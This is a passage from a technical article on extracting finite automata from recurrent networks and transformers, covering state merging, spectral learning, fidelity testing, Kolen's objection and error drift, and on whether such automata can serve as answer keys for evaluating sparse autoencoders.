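| 4 | No three a's in a row | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Even number of a's and even number of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | Number of a's minus number of b's divisible by 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
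| 7 | Some b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any group may be empty | 4 | 57.4% | 99.6% |

The state counts leave out the garbage state, so some are one lower than in papers that include it. Both methods recovered languages 5 and 6, which have permutation automata, but had trouble with language 7. K-means collapsed it to a single state, and state merging found the exact DFA in three of five runs.

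Merrill and Tsilivis then compared the same RNN at two stages of training on language 6. It classified its test strings perfectly after both two and twenty passes through the training data, but the program needed far fewer strings to extract the correct DFA from the later version. On most of the languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training continued. The hidden states were changing even though the answers stayed the same, so an internal state graph is valid only for the point in training when it was extracted.

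Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extend state merging to inputs that are real numbers in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. In their lattice automata, each arrow carries an interval of numbers instead of a symbol. The researcher divides the input range into classes. The program then builds a prefix tree over these classes and stores, for each state, a box enclosing all the hidden states that reached it. It merges two states if the network's outputs match and the centres of their boxes point in similar directions, with similarity again judged by a threshold set by hand. If two sequences fall into the same classes but get different outputs, the classes are too coarse and the researcher has to refine them.

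In their corrected results, which replace an earlier version with programming errors, the automata extracted for the seven Tomita languages have 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states, the minimal size for each, and all have 100% fidelity. The results are the same on seven new versions in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one letter and numbers from −10 up to 0 replace the other. This is a smaller step than it seems, because the researcher supplies a division of the inputs at zero, which turns the numbers back into two letters. The 100% fidelity for language 6 is also puzzling, because the RNN was 99.89% accurate and a correct three-state counter should sometimes disagree with it. Either the two scores come from different strings, or the extracted automaton isn't quite the target.

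### Where redundant states come from

Nearly all these methods end with minimisation, usually by John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm. The algorithm first divides the states into two blocks, accepting and rejecting. It then splits any block whose states go to different blocks on the same symbol, and stops when no block needs splitting. Each final block becomes one state of the minimal automaton.

A network that computes parity might also store the last symbol. Its graph would then have five states: the start state, two even states (one for each last symbol) and two odd states. The start and even states form the rejecting block, and the odd states form the accepting block. From every state, a 1 leads to the other block and a 0 stays in the same block, so neither block splits and the result is the two-state parity machine. The answer key therefore omits the last symbol, although the network still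 stores it.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, show that training produces redundant states even in a network that has learned parity perfectly. They trained an RNN with 100 hidden units on every string of up to ten symbols, starting from small random weights. It went on to answer correctly on much longer strings, which they tested up to 10,000 symbols. After each pass through the training data they extracted an automaton, using a simple rule. Every training string leads to a hidden state, and two hidden states count as the same if the distance between them is less than a hundredth of the standard deviation of all the hidden states.

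At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the small weights kept the hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. The network had memorised the data and did no better than before on longer strings. Just as the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough of them had merged, every transition led to an existing state, the automaton became finite, and the error dropped at all string lengths at once. The final automaton still had far more than two states, and Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

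Their explanation for the merging rests on continuity. Suppose two prefixes should get the same output and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other's hidden state closer to it will usually improve the other's output too, since nearby hidden states give similar outputs. To turn this into a formula, van Rossem and Saxe consider two hidden states that are already close, treat them as free to move, and follow the effect of training. The squared distance between them ends up at

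A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B² is proportional to the average squared difference between the correct outputs after the two prefixes, taken over all continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations. The final distance is zero only if B = 0 and A is negative, which roughly amounts to

y*₁,ᵢ = y*₂,ᵢ for every continuation i, and C < N · G^(n−m).

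Here y*₁,ᵢ and y*₂,ᵢ are the correct outputs when continuation i follows the first and second prefixes, respectively. N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter prefix. G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies distances, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network.

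The first part of the condition is the Myhill–Nerode test, restricted to the training data. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged passed it, agreeing on every possible future output. The second part explains why some pairs that agreed did not merge. Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so long prefixes merge more easily than short ones. If G is 0.1, each extra symbol in the prefixes multiplies G^(n−m) by ten and only about halves N, since fewer continuations fit into ten symbols. As predicted, mergers began only above a certain prefix length. Many longer pairs that could have merged also stayed apart, perhaps because they never came close enough during training.

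The condition also implies that merging needs enough data and small enough initial weights, and the experiments showed a sharp boundary. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network kept its tree and performed at chance on strings of 100 symbols. Once both requirements were met, it got them all right. Random automata with up to seven states gave similar results. The theory leaves out noise, regularisation and interactions beyond a single pair, so it can't predict the exact graph. But the basic pattern is well supported. In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues had already seen the number of extracted states rise and then fall in a network with four hidden neurons.

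The minimal automaton can therefore be the wrong standard for checking an SAE, even when the network has learned the target perfectly. If an SAE has several latents for the odd state of parity, the SAE might be at fault, or the latents might track redundant states in the network.

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer to subtract modulo 96 and counted the distinguishable states in its hidden layer during training. The hidden states showed no clear merging, but the attention patterns, which record how strongly each position draws on the others, first multiplied and then merged. These counts depend on a threshold that van Rossem and Saxe picked by hand. They report that any much larger or smaller value gave either a single state or the maximum number throughout training.

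### Spectral extraction

It is possible to avoid deciding which hidden states are close. Spectral extraction builds a weighted automaton from the network's outputs alone, using a Hankel matrix. This is an infinite table with a row for every prefix p, a column for every suffix s, and the output f(ps) in each cell, much like the observation table of L* but with numbers in place of yes and no. If f is 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number, one corner of the table for parity looks like this:

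| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 0 | Suffix 1 | Suffix 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table has only two different rows, however far it extends, and neither is a multiple of the other. Its rank, the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others, is therefore 2. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) restates a classical theorem that the rank is finite exactly when some weighted automaton computes f. The rank then equals the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

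*Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) gives the recipe for building the automaton. Take a finite block H of the table and split it into a product H = PS. For each symbol σ, fill a second block H_σ with the outputs f(pσs). The row of P for the empty prefix gives the starting weights, the column of S for the empty suffix gives the stopping weights, and the transition matrix for σ is

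A_σ = P⁺ H_σ S⁺,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse if there is one.

For parity, the prefixes ε and 1 and the suffixes ε and 1 are enough. H has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). H₀ is the same, because a 0 changes nothing, and H₁ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If P is the identity matrix, then S = H, the starting weights are (1, 0) and the stopping weights are (0, 1). A₀ is the identity, and A₁ swaps the two weights. On the string 1101, the first two 1s change the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back, the 0 leaves them at (1, 0), and the last 1 changes them to (0, 1). Multiplying by the stopping weights gives 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

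Small errors in a trained network's outputs give nearly every block of the Hankel matrix full rank. The researcher therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which splits the block into components ordered by size, and keeps only the largest ones. The researcher chooses by hand how many to keep and which prefixes and suffixes to use. The result needs no separate minimisation because it is already the smallest weighted automaton for the chosen rank. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses spectral learning on finite parts of the Hankel matrix as the last step in reducing a transformer to a weighted automaton.

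However, the states of a weighted automaton are not the states of a DFA. If the network outputs −1 for odd and 1 for even, each 1 in the input flips the sign of the output. The rank of H then drops to 1, and a weighted automaton with a single state computes parity, although the minimal DFA still has two states. Different ways of splitting H into P and S also give different weights for the same function. It therefore makes little sense to expect one SAE latent for each state of a spectral automaton.

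### The circularity problem

Grouping hidden states into cells, clusters or merged branches is already an interpretation of the activations. If an SAE then finds the same groups, both methods may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way because they rely on similar assumptions. K-means minimises squared distances and an SAE minimises squared reconstruction error, so both respond most strongly to whatever varies most.

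Suppose an RNN stores the last symbol as +5 or −5 along one direction and the parity as +0.5 or −0.5 along another. K-means with two clusters will separate the hidden states by last symbol. An SAE with few latents will probably do the same, because ignoring the last symbol adds a hundred times as much squared error as ignoring the parity. The two methods would then agree even though both miss parity, which determines the answer. Measuring fidelity reveals the mistake, since an automaton that tracks only the last symbol gets parity right about half the time.

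Fidelity does not expose a false split. Suppose the hidden states for "odd" form one long, continuous cloud. If k is too high, k-means cuts the cloud in two, and an SAE may cover it with two latents, one for each end. The extracted automaton still gives every answer correctly, so its fidelity stays at 100%, and the agreement between the methods seems to confirm a boundary that doesn't exist. Minimisation would remove the false split, but it would also remove a real distinction, such as which symbol came last. The internal state graph, which comes closest to what an SAE examines, is therefore also the answer key least protected against shared errors.

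An automaton extracted from outputs alone avoids the problem because its errors come from a different source than the SAE's. L* produces such an automaton if its test strings don't depend on the hidden states. But the automaton can't show how many redundant states a network has, so a researcher has to use the activations and choose a threshold to count them. In van Rossem and Saxe's transformer, the state count ranged from one to the maximum depending on the threshold. When the count varies that much, a researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the SAE's latents can make the counts match almost regardless of what the SAE found.

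## How far an extracted automaton can be trusted

A researcher who can tune a threshold until an automaton looks right needs a check that the tuning cannot influence. The obvious one is to run the network and the automaton on new strings and count how often they agree. This share is the automaton's fidelity:

fidelity = P(A(w) = R(w)), with w drawn from D.

Here A(w) is the automaton's output for the string w, R(w) is the network's output, and D is the distribution of the test strings. An automaton's fidelity therefore depends on how the test strings are chosen.

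If a network has learned perfectly to accept only strings made up entirely of 1s, an automaton that rejects everything disagrees with it on one in 1,024 random binary strings of ten symbols, so the automaton's fidelity is 99.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, its fidelity is 50%.

Weiss and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with balanced parentheses. They measured fidelity on the training sets, where more than half of the strings were balanced. The automata from their guided search agreed with the networks on 99.98% of these strings. Those from random sampling only reached depth 2 or 3, yet still agreed on 87.12% and 94.19%. The guided search had stopped at depth 8 and the training strings went down to depth 11, but evidently so few were deeper than 8 that failing on them barely lowered the agreement.

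Slimi and colleagues usefully separate two kinds of disagreement between the automaton and the network. If the automaton accepts strings that the network rejects, the extraction has probably merged states that the network keeps separate. If it rejects strings that the network accepts, the sample used to extract it may have been too small.

Rare disagreements between a network and its automaton are the hardest to find by random testing. If the two differ on exactly the strings that contain twenty 1s in a row, a 100-symbol random binary string is very unlikely to reveal it. Such a run can begin at the first symbol, with probability 2⁻²⁰, or directly after a 0 at any of 80 later positions, with probability 2⁻²¹ each. The total is 82/2²¹, or about 0.00004, so 1,000 tests have only a 4% chance of finding the disagreement.

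| Length of test strings | Share with twenty 1s in a row | Chance that 1,000 tests include one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.00004 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 37% |

Testing a string of twenty 1s would reveal the disagreement immediately, which is a good reason to use hand-picked strings and guided searches as well as random testing.

### How many strings to test

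Angluin turned this kind of arithmetic into a guarantee. The experimenter fixes a distribution and two small numbers: ε, the share of disagreement to tolerate, and δ, the acceptable risk of ending up with an automaton that is worse than that. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the teacher tests

q_i = (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

independent random strings, rounded up, and confirms the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. An automaton that disagrees on more than a share ε of the strings passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^(q_i). This is less than e^(−ε·q_i), which is at most δ/2^i. Adding up δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on gives a total risk of at most δ, however many queries the learner makes.

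With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 strings, the second 439 and the tenth 993. The size of the network doesn't matter, and the number of states matters only because a larger automaton may need more queries. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) derives the same sample size for Moore machines. (Readers who look up the formula should check what δ means. In *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) it is the confidence, 0.95 in this example, so the formula contains 1/(1 − δ).)

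An automaton that is wrong only on runs of twenty 1s passes this test, because its error rate of 0.004% is far below the 1% tolerance. Lowering ε to 0.003% would rule it out, but the first query would then take about 123,000 strings. The networks in these experiments are small enough to run that many.

A similar rule applies to fidelity scores measured after extraction. If the network and the automaton agree on N fresh random strings, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/N of the distribution. A perfect score on 1,000 strings, such as several that Merrill and Tsilivis report, is therefore compatible with disagreement on up to about 0.3% of the distribution.

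The choice of distribution remains the weak point. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) used Angluin's sample size to extract grammars for nested languages, such as balanced brackets, from transformers. Their starting method runs the network only on well-matched strings and records all others as rejected. For a transformer trained on one type of bracket, it produced an automaton with 2 states. When they also ran the network on badly matched strings, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states, because the transformer accepts some of those strings. The grammars from the two versions agreed on every well-matched string in a random sample, so testing only such strings would probably not have revealed the difference.

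One accepted string with unbalanced brackets is enough to refute the small grammar. But da Silva and Yovine note that finding no such string is weaker evidence when the learner's own search chose the strings, because Angluin's bound requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. The same applies to the guided search of Weiss and colleagues, which is good at finding disagreements. When it finds none, a researcher still needs a fresh random sample to estimate the automaton's fidelity.

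### A correct target that the network does not follow

Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers on each of seven languages to predict the automaton's state after each symbol, using 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. They then tested the transformers and the extracted automata on 1,000 strings of 100 symbols. The percentages below cover the last ten positions of each test string, averaged over the three runs. In the two "row" languages, each symbol is a step left or right along a row of squares, and a step into the wall has no effect.

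| Language | Transformer is correct | Extracted machine agrees with transformer | Runs that gave the exact target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Row of two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Row of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
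| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

For five of the languages, extraction returned the target in every run. In "Starts with 1", one transformer failed to learn the language. When all three runs return the target, the two percentages must be equal, because the extracted machine and the target are the same. The 95% for the row of three squares therefore means that these transformers don't perfectly match the machine extracted from them.

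Even a perfect score can mislead. On brackets of depth 2, the transformers averaged only about 45 symbols before their first mistake, yet they got the last ten positions right. By then, nearly every test string has probably broken the rules and left the automaton permanently in its garbage state, which makes the last positions the easiest to predict.

Extraction went badly wrong on parity. Two of the three runs returned exactly the two-state parity machine, in 0.12 and 0.24 seconds, but agreement with the transformers on long strings averaged 49.6% across the three runs, no better than chance. The published figures don't separate the runs, but if both exact machines had been faithful, the average would have been at least two thirds. At least one of them must therefore have disagreed with its transformer on a quarter of the positions or more. The third run reached its 30-second time limit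 and returned a large machine, which matched its transformer slightly better than the target did.

The parity transformers were correct for about 17 symbols on average. The search for counterexamples starts with the shortest strings, and it evidently stopped before it reached any on which these transformers fail. The extracted automaton therefore passed the check even though the networks do not implement it on long inputs. If someone trained an SAE on activations from 100-symbol strings and looked for "even" and "odd", the SAE might well fail, but that would not show a flaw in the SAE. An extracted automaton can serve as an answer key only for activations from lengths at which its fidelity is high, which for these transformers means well below the 32 symbols they were trained on.

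### When the target is the wrong answer key

Adriaensen and Maene repeated the experiment with training sets that contained only accepted strings.

| Language | Transformer is correct | Extracted machine agrees with transformer | Runs that gave the exact target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1 | 41.7% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Only 1s | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Row of two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
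| Row of three squares | 99.2% | 99.2% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 0% | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 0% | 62.1% | 0 of 3 |
| Parity | 47.1% | 51.7% | 2 of 3 |

For "Only 1s" and "Starts with 1", the extracted automata matched the transformers perfectly, but none was the target automaton because they all lacked the garbage state. Without it, the automaton for "Only 1s" has a single state that accepts every string, which is a reasonable thing to learn from data in which every string is accepted.

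Results for the languages without a garbage state changed little. A transformer learns from every prefix of a training string. In parity, the prefixes of an accepted string include many with an even number of 1s, so training covers both states.

The "2 of 3" entry for brackets of depth 1 can't be right as it stands. If two runs had given the full target, their agreement with transformers that were 0% correct would also have been 0%, not 100%. Adriaensen and Maene say the machines for this language lack the garbage state, so the entry may count those machines.

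Sequence accuracy, a common measure of success, would have hidden the problem. It applies to networks that list the symbols that may come next, and it treats a string as accepted if the network listed each of its symbols, and then the end of the string, as permissible. A string is rejected at its first forbidden symbol, so the network's predictions in the garbage state never count. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a network could reach a perfect score on balanced brackets while implementing the machine for a row of squares.

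If an SAE trained on such a network had no latent for the garbage state, it would look incomplete compared with the target, even though the network has no garbage state.

### Kolen's objection

So far the question has been whether the automaton gives the same answers as the network. John Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) gives two arguments for a deeper doubt, about whether a recurrent network has states at all before an observer divides its continuous hidden space into regions.

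One objection to extraction rests on the same definition of a state as the Myhill–Nerode test. Kolen built a network with three hidden units and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points no longer all gave the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. A grid would have put the starting points in one cell and counted them as one state, even though their outputs later differ. A finer grid only delays the split. Under the rule x → 2x mod 1, another of Kolen's examples, a gap of 0.001 grows to about 0.5 in nine steps, and a gap of 0.000001 does so in nineteen.

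In Kolen's other argument, an observer looks at a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes "l" or "r" depending on which side of a line the dot is on. Wheels of different speeds produce runs such as rrrlll and rrrrlll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. No finite automaton can recognise the set of all such runs, because it would have to count the r's without limit, but an automaton with a stack for memory can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, even a stack is not enough, although the wheels are the same.

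The second argument is weaker than it looks. A single wheel produces at most three different runs, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set, so the complexity comes as much from pooling many wheels as from the choice of regions. The example still raises a concern about cyclic counters, because a network could count modulo 3 by rotating a point a third of a circle each time it reads a 1.

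Kolen does not object to extraction when the goal is the automaton and the researcher then discards the network. The objection applies to checking interpretability tools, because that requires keeping the network.

The main theoretical reply is Casey's 1996 proof, in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, that the hidden space has to mirror the minimal automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out what this requires. Each automaton state q has its own region X_q of hidden space, and the regions don't overlap. The network starts in the region of the start state, and every point in a region gives the right output. Each symbol σ must also carry the whole region into the region of the next state:

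f_σ(X_q) ⊆ X_δ(q,σ).

Here f_σ is the network's update on the symbol σ, and δ is the automaton's transition function. In Kolen's chaotic network no small region could meet this condition, because its points soon scatter. Researchers can use the condition to test the objection, by recording many hidden states in each region and checking that, on each symbol, they all move to the same region. Most extraction methods skip this check, because they follow only one hidden state per region or choose the transition by majority vote.

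Each of Casey's regions can contain all the hidden states that behave alike from then on, so the regions correspond to the states of the minimal automaton. The theorem doesn't determine how to divide a region further, for instance into the redundant states that training leaves behind. Kolen's objection is therefore much weaker against the minimal automaton, but just as strong against the internal state graph.

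Results on noise support Casey's side. Casey (1998) repaired an earlier proof, in *Correction to Proof*, that RNNs with noisy hidden states can reliably perform only finite-state computations. Maass and Orponen showed in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces a broad class of analog computers to the power of finite automata. Noise would erase the tiny differences between hidden states that a chaotic network depends on. These results apply only loosely to real networks, since rounding errors on a computer aren't random.

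The method of Weiss and colleagues addresses Kolen's objection in practice. It separates two states only when the network has produced different outputs after the same suffix, which is all that Kolen's own definition of a state requires.

### What can be proved

If Casey's condition holds for every region and symbol, the network and the automaton agree on all strings, because the network starts in the correct region, each symbol moves it to the correct next region, and every region gives the correct output. So exact equivalence is sometimes provable, but no procedure can decide it for every network.

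The only hard part is comparing the extracted DFA with the network. Comparing it with the target is easy because, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes, checking two DFAs for equivalence takes only polynomial time.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also conclude from their undecidability proof for RNNs with weighted outputs that no algorithm can compute a distance between such an RNN and a probabilistic automaton, because a distance of zero would mean that the two are equivalent. They add that checking only strings up to a length m is possible in principle but takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof uses an alphabet with one letter, so there are only m + 1 strings to check, and the time is exponential in the number of binary digits in m, not in m itself. With two letters, there are about 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 symbols.

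If the weights the RNN assigns to strings form a proper probability distribution, however, an algorithm can decide whether the RNN and the automaton differ by more than c in the probability they give any string. It lists strings until they make up at least 1 − c of the total probability under both models. No other string can then have a probability above c under either model, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c.

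The list may be extremely long, however, and even for strings of limited length the problem is NP-hard. The proof builds a logic puzzle into the automaton so that finding the string with the largest gap solves the puzzle. The RNN in the proof has no memory and needs only two bits per number, so limited precision doesn't make the problem easier. But all the difficulty in this construction comes from the automaton, which grows with the puzzle, so the proof doesn't show that comparing a network with a three-state counter is hard.

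Marzouk and de la Higuera also consider RNNs that accept a string when its weight reaches a threshold. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an RNN and a given DFA accept any string in common. They list exact equivalence with a DFA as an open question, but their result seems to answer it. An algorithm for equivalence could determine whether the RNN accepts any string by comparing it with a DFA that rejects everything. This is the same as deciding whether the RNN has a string in common with a DFA that accepts everything.

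### How errors build up with length

Casey's condition requires the network to keep its hidden states inside their regions, however long the string is. Many recent recurrent networks can't do this because their update is affine, meaning that each symbol changes the hidden state h to Ah + b, where A and b depend on the symbol but not on h. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that such a network can't correct its errors if it represents the automaton's states exactly.

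The modulo-3 counter shows why. Three 1s bring every remainder back to itself, so their combined effect on the hidden state, A′h + b′, must leave the points c₀, c₁ and c₂ for the three remainders where they are. Subtracting the equation for c₀ from the one for c₁ gives

A′(c₁ − c₀) = c₁ − c₀,

and the same holds for every other pair. The map therefore preserves any displacement along the lines between the states. If the hidden state has slipped a little from c₀ towards c₁, it is still off by the same amount after three more 1s, and new errors add to the old.

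A network that turns a point by 120.5° at every 1, instead of 120°, drifts by 0.5° each time. After 120 ones the point is 60° off, halfway to the next state, and the network is about to start giving wrong answers. In general, the number of steps before a network starts making errors is roughly half the distance between its closest states, divided by the average drift per step.

Chung and colleagues trained recurrent networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, adding numbers modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as each symbol rearranges them. The table gives the longest tested length at which a one-layer network was at least 90% accurate, taking the best result across several settings and three random starts.

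| Network | Update | Parity | Modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | Did not learn | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 | 100 | Did not learn |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Token-gated RNN | Affine | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| tanh RNN | Not affine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | Not affine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

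When Chung and colleagues added noise to the hidden state, the tanh RNN shrank the error by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The affine networks either damped everything at a fixed rate or amplified the error. An affine network can still last for many steps. With two layers, the token-gated RNN also reached 1,000 on the three objects.

Chung and colleagues also predicted this failure from a ratio, the average spread of the hidden states within one automaton state divided by the distance between the two closest states. Across the affine networks they trained on the three objects, the step at which this ratio passed one half predicted when accuracy would fail, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Accuracy usually held until the ratio was close to 1, so the hidden states within an automaton state can spread out for a long time while fidelity stays high. An SAE that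 separates the states cleanly near the start of a string may blur them later, even though the automaton still correctly describes the network's answers.

Parity is a poor test of stability. An affine network can compute it by reflecting the hidden state through the midpoint between "even" and "odd" at every 1. Each reflection flips the sign of the existing error, so a constant drift largely cancels out, and the answer stays right as long as the error is smaller than the margin. A network that stays correct for 1,000 symbols on parity therefore may not be correcting its errors. Counting modulo 3 or higher is a better test.

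This analysis doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, which have no hidden state to drift, but they have a different problem with length. According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers learn to track states fairly efficiently at one fixed length, but need far more training data to handle several lengths, even when the training data include all those lengths. High fidelity at 32 symbols may therefore be a poor guide to fidelity at 20 or 40, and researchers should measure it at each length they intend to use.

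Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, fall in between. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that looping lets them track states over longer sequences, but that accuracy still approaches chance on much longer ones. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) offers a simple model of this decline. If each step goes wrong with probability h and the network never recovers, the probability that it is still correct after K steps is (1 − h)^K. With h = 0.01, this is 72% after 32 steps and 37% after 100. In parity, a second mistake cancels the first, so the share of correct answers is (1 + (1 − 2h)^K)/2, or 76% and 57% at the same lengths.

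*Beyond the Training Horizon* also describes an experiment in which a looped transformer had to follow a chain of links through a knowledge graph. Partway along a 30-link chain, it picked the correct next link only 5.5% of the time. When given the hidden state from the same point in a run on just the first 20 links, it picked correctly 83.6% of the time. The network could still apply its rule for choosing the next link, but the longer input had damaged the state the rule works on. An automaton can therefore have low fidelity on long strings and still correctly describe what the network does at each step.

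## What it means for a tool to recover the states: theory and scoring

A claim that a network has an automaton's states should cover each step as well as the answers. For an RNN this claim has an exact form. Let x be a hidden state, s an input symbol, f the network's update and d the automaton's transition function. The network has the automaton's states if there is a map h from hidden states to automaton states with

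h(f(x, s)) = d(h(x), s)

for every symbol s and every hidden state x that the network can reach. The network's output at x must also equal the label of the state h(x), and h must send the initial hidden state to the start state. It then makes no difference whether we update the network and translate the result, or translate first and then move the automaton. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call a mapping with this property consistent, and they apply the same test to algorithms other than automata. Casey's condition on regions of the hidden space is the same requirement, since the region for a state q consists of hidden states that h sends to q.

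The map from hidden states to automaton states may be many-to-one. A network that counts modulo 3 and also stores the last symbol has several hidden states for each remainder, and so does one with redundant states left over from training. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) allows this in its definition of an abstraction, which requires only that every high-level value has at least one low-level counterpart. But one hidden state can't stand for two automaton states that lead to different outputs on some continuation, because an RNN's hidden state determines everything the network does afterwards.

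This argument implies that a suitable h exists for every RNN that answers correctly on all strings, so we learn nothing more about the mechanism from its existence. We can define h by mapping each hidden state to the state the minimal automaton reaches on any prefix that leads to that hidden state. The choice of prefix doesn't matter, because prefixes with the same hidden state get the same answers after every continuation, and the minimal automaton therefore puts them in the same state. The equation then holds. A researcher learns something only if h is simple, for instance a linear readout, and still works on strings that weren't used to fit it.

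A transformer has no f, so the condition has to refer to prefixes. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream after the second layer at the latest position, and let x(w) be the activations there after the prefix w. The condition becomes

h(x(ws)) = d(h(x(w)), s),

where ws is w followed by s. As with the activations just before unembedding, no single place has to separate the prefixes 1 and 11, because the network can look back at the earlier symbols. If a probe finds no states at the chosen place, they may be somewhere else, or the network may have found a way to do without them.

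### One automaton, several algorithms

The minimal automaton determines which prefixes a network must treat differently, but not how the network does it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al.) shows how much the methods can differ. A transformer could imitate an RNN by using one layer per symbol, so a string of 100 symbols would need 100 layers. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the string, and proves that every finite automaton has one whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length.

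The construction treats each symbol as a function from states to states. In the modulo-3 counter, a 1 is the function "add 1" and a 0 is "add 0". Functions can be combined in any grouping, so the network can combine those of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one function covers the whole string. For the string 10100111, the four pairs add 1, 1, 1 and 2. The first half then adds 2, the second adds 3, which is 0 modulo 3, and the whole string adds 2. Eight symbols take three rounds, and 100 take seven. After the second round, the activations for the second half contain "add 0", although the counter is in state 2 at the end of the string. A probe for the current state would fail there, even though the network works perfectly.

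Some automata have even shallower solutions, such as the one-layer counter described earlier. For parity, attention can average the symbols read so far, which for 1101 gives 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Multiplying each average by its position gives the counts 1, 2, 2 and 3, which the MLP converts into odd, even, even and odd. If the network stores the intermediate count as a distance along a line, odd and even counts alternate, so no linear probe can separate them there, though one could succeed after the MLP.

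Liu and colleagues extend this to a large class of automata with a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. Roughly, the theorem breaks a finite automaton into a cascade of simple machines, each of which reads the input together with the states of the machines before it. Automata called solvable need only two kinds of machine: counters modulo a prime number, and memory units that hold a value until a symbol overwrites it. A modulo-4 counter, for example, splits into two parity machines that act as the digits of a binary number. The low digit flips at every 1, and the high digit flips only when a 1 arrives while the low digit is 1.

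One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. It simulates a counter by summing and a memory unit by attending to the latest overwriting symbol. The depth of the cascade depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string, though the required width can be enormous. Some automata aren't solvable, such as one that tracks the order of five objects under arbitrary rearrangements. For these, no constant-depth solution of reasonable width exists unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

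These results concern what transformers can represent, so Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to see what they learn. On each of 19 automata, the best of 20 networks exceeded 99% accuracy on strings of 100 symbols, with at most 16 layers. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks found the solutions in their proofs. For parity, though, the errors suggest that the networks counted the 1s, because accuracy depended on how many 1s the string contained and fell when their share moved away from the half seen in training. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and favour recent positions, the networks learned a step-by-step solution and stayed accurate on longer strings. So the same kind of network can learn two different algorithms for the same automaton.

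Activations can sometimes reveal which algorithm a network uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The set of valid strings is finite, so a DFA can recognise it, and every correct network has the same minimal automaton. Four of their six hand-written algorithms sort the numbers, and the other two count them to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 network variants of each algorithm and compared networks by how well a linear transformation maps one network's activations to another's. Their score is near 1 if two networks resemble each other as closely as each resembles its own variants. It was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method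 can show that two networks work alike, but identifying their algorithm still requires a reference network whose algorithm is known.

### How many explanations fit one network

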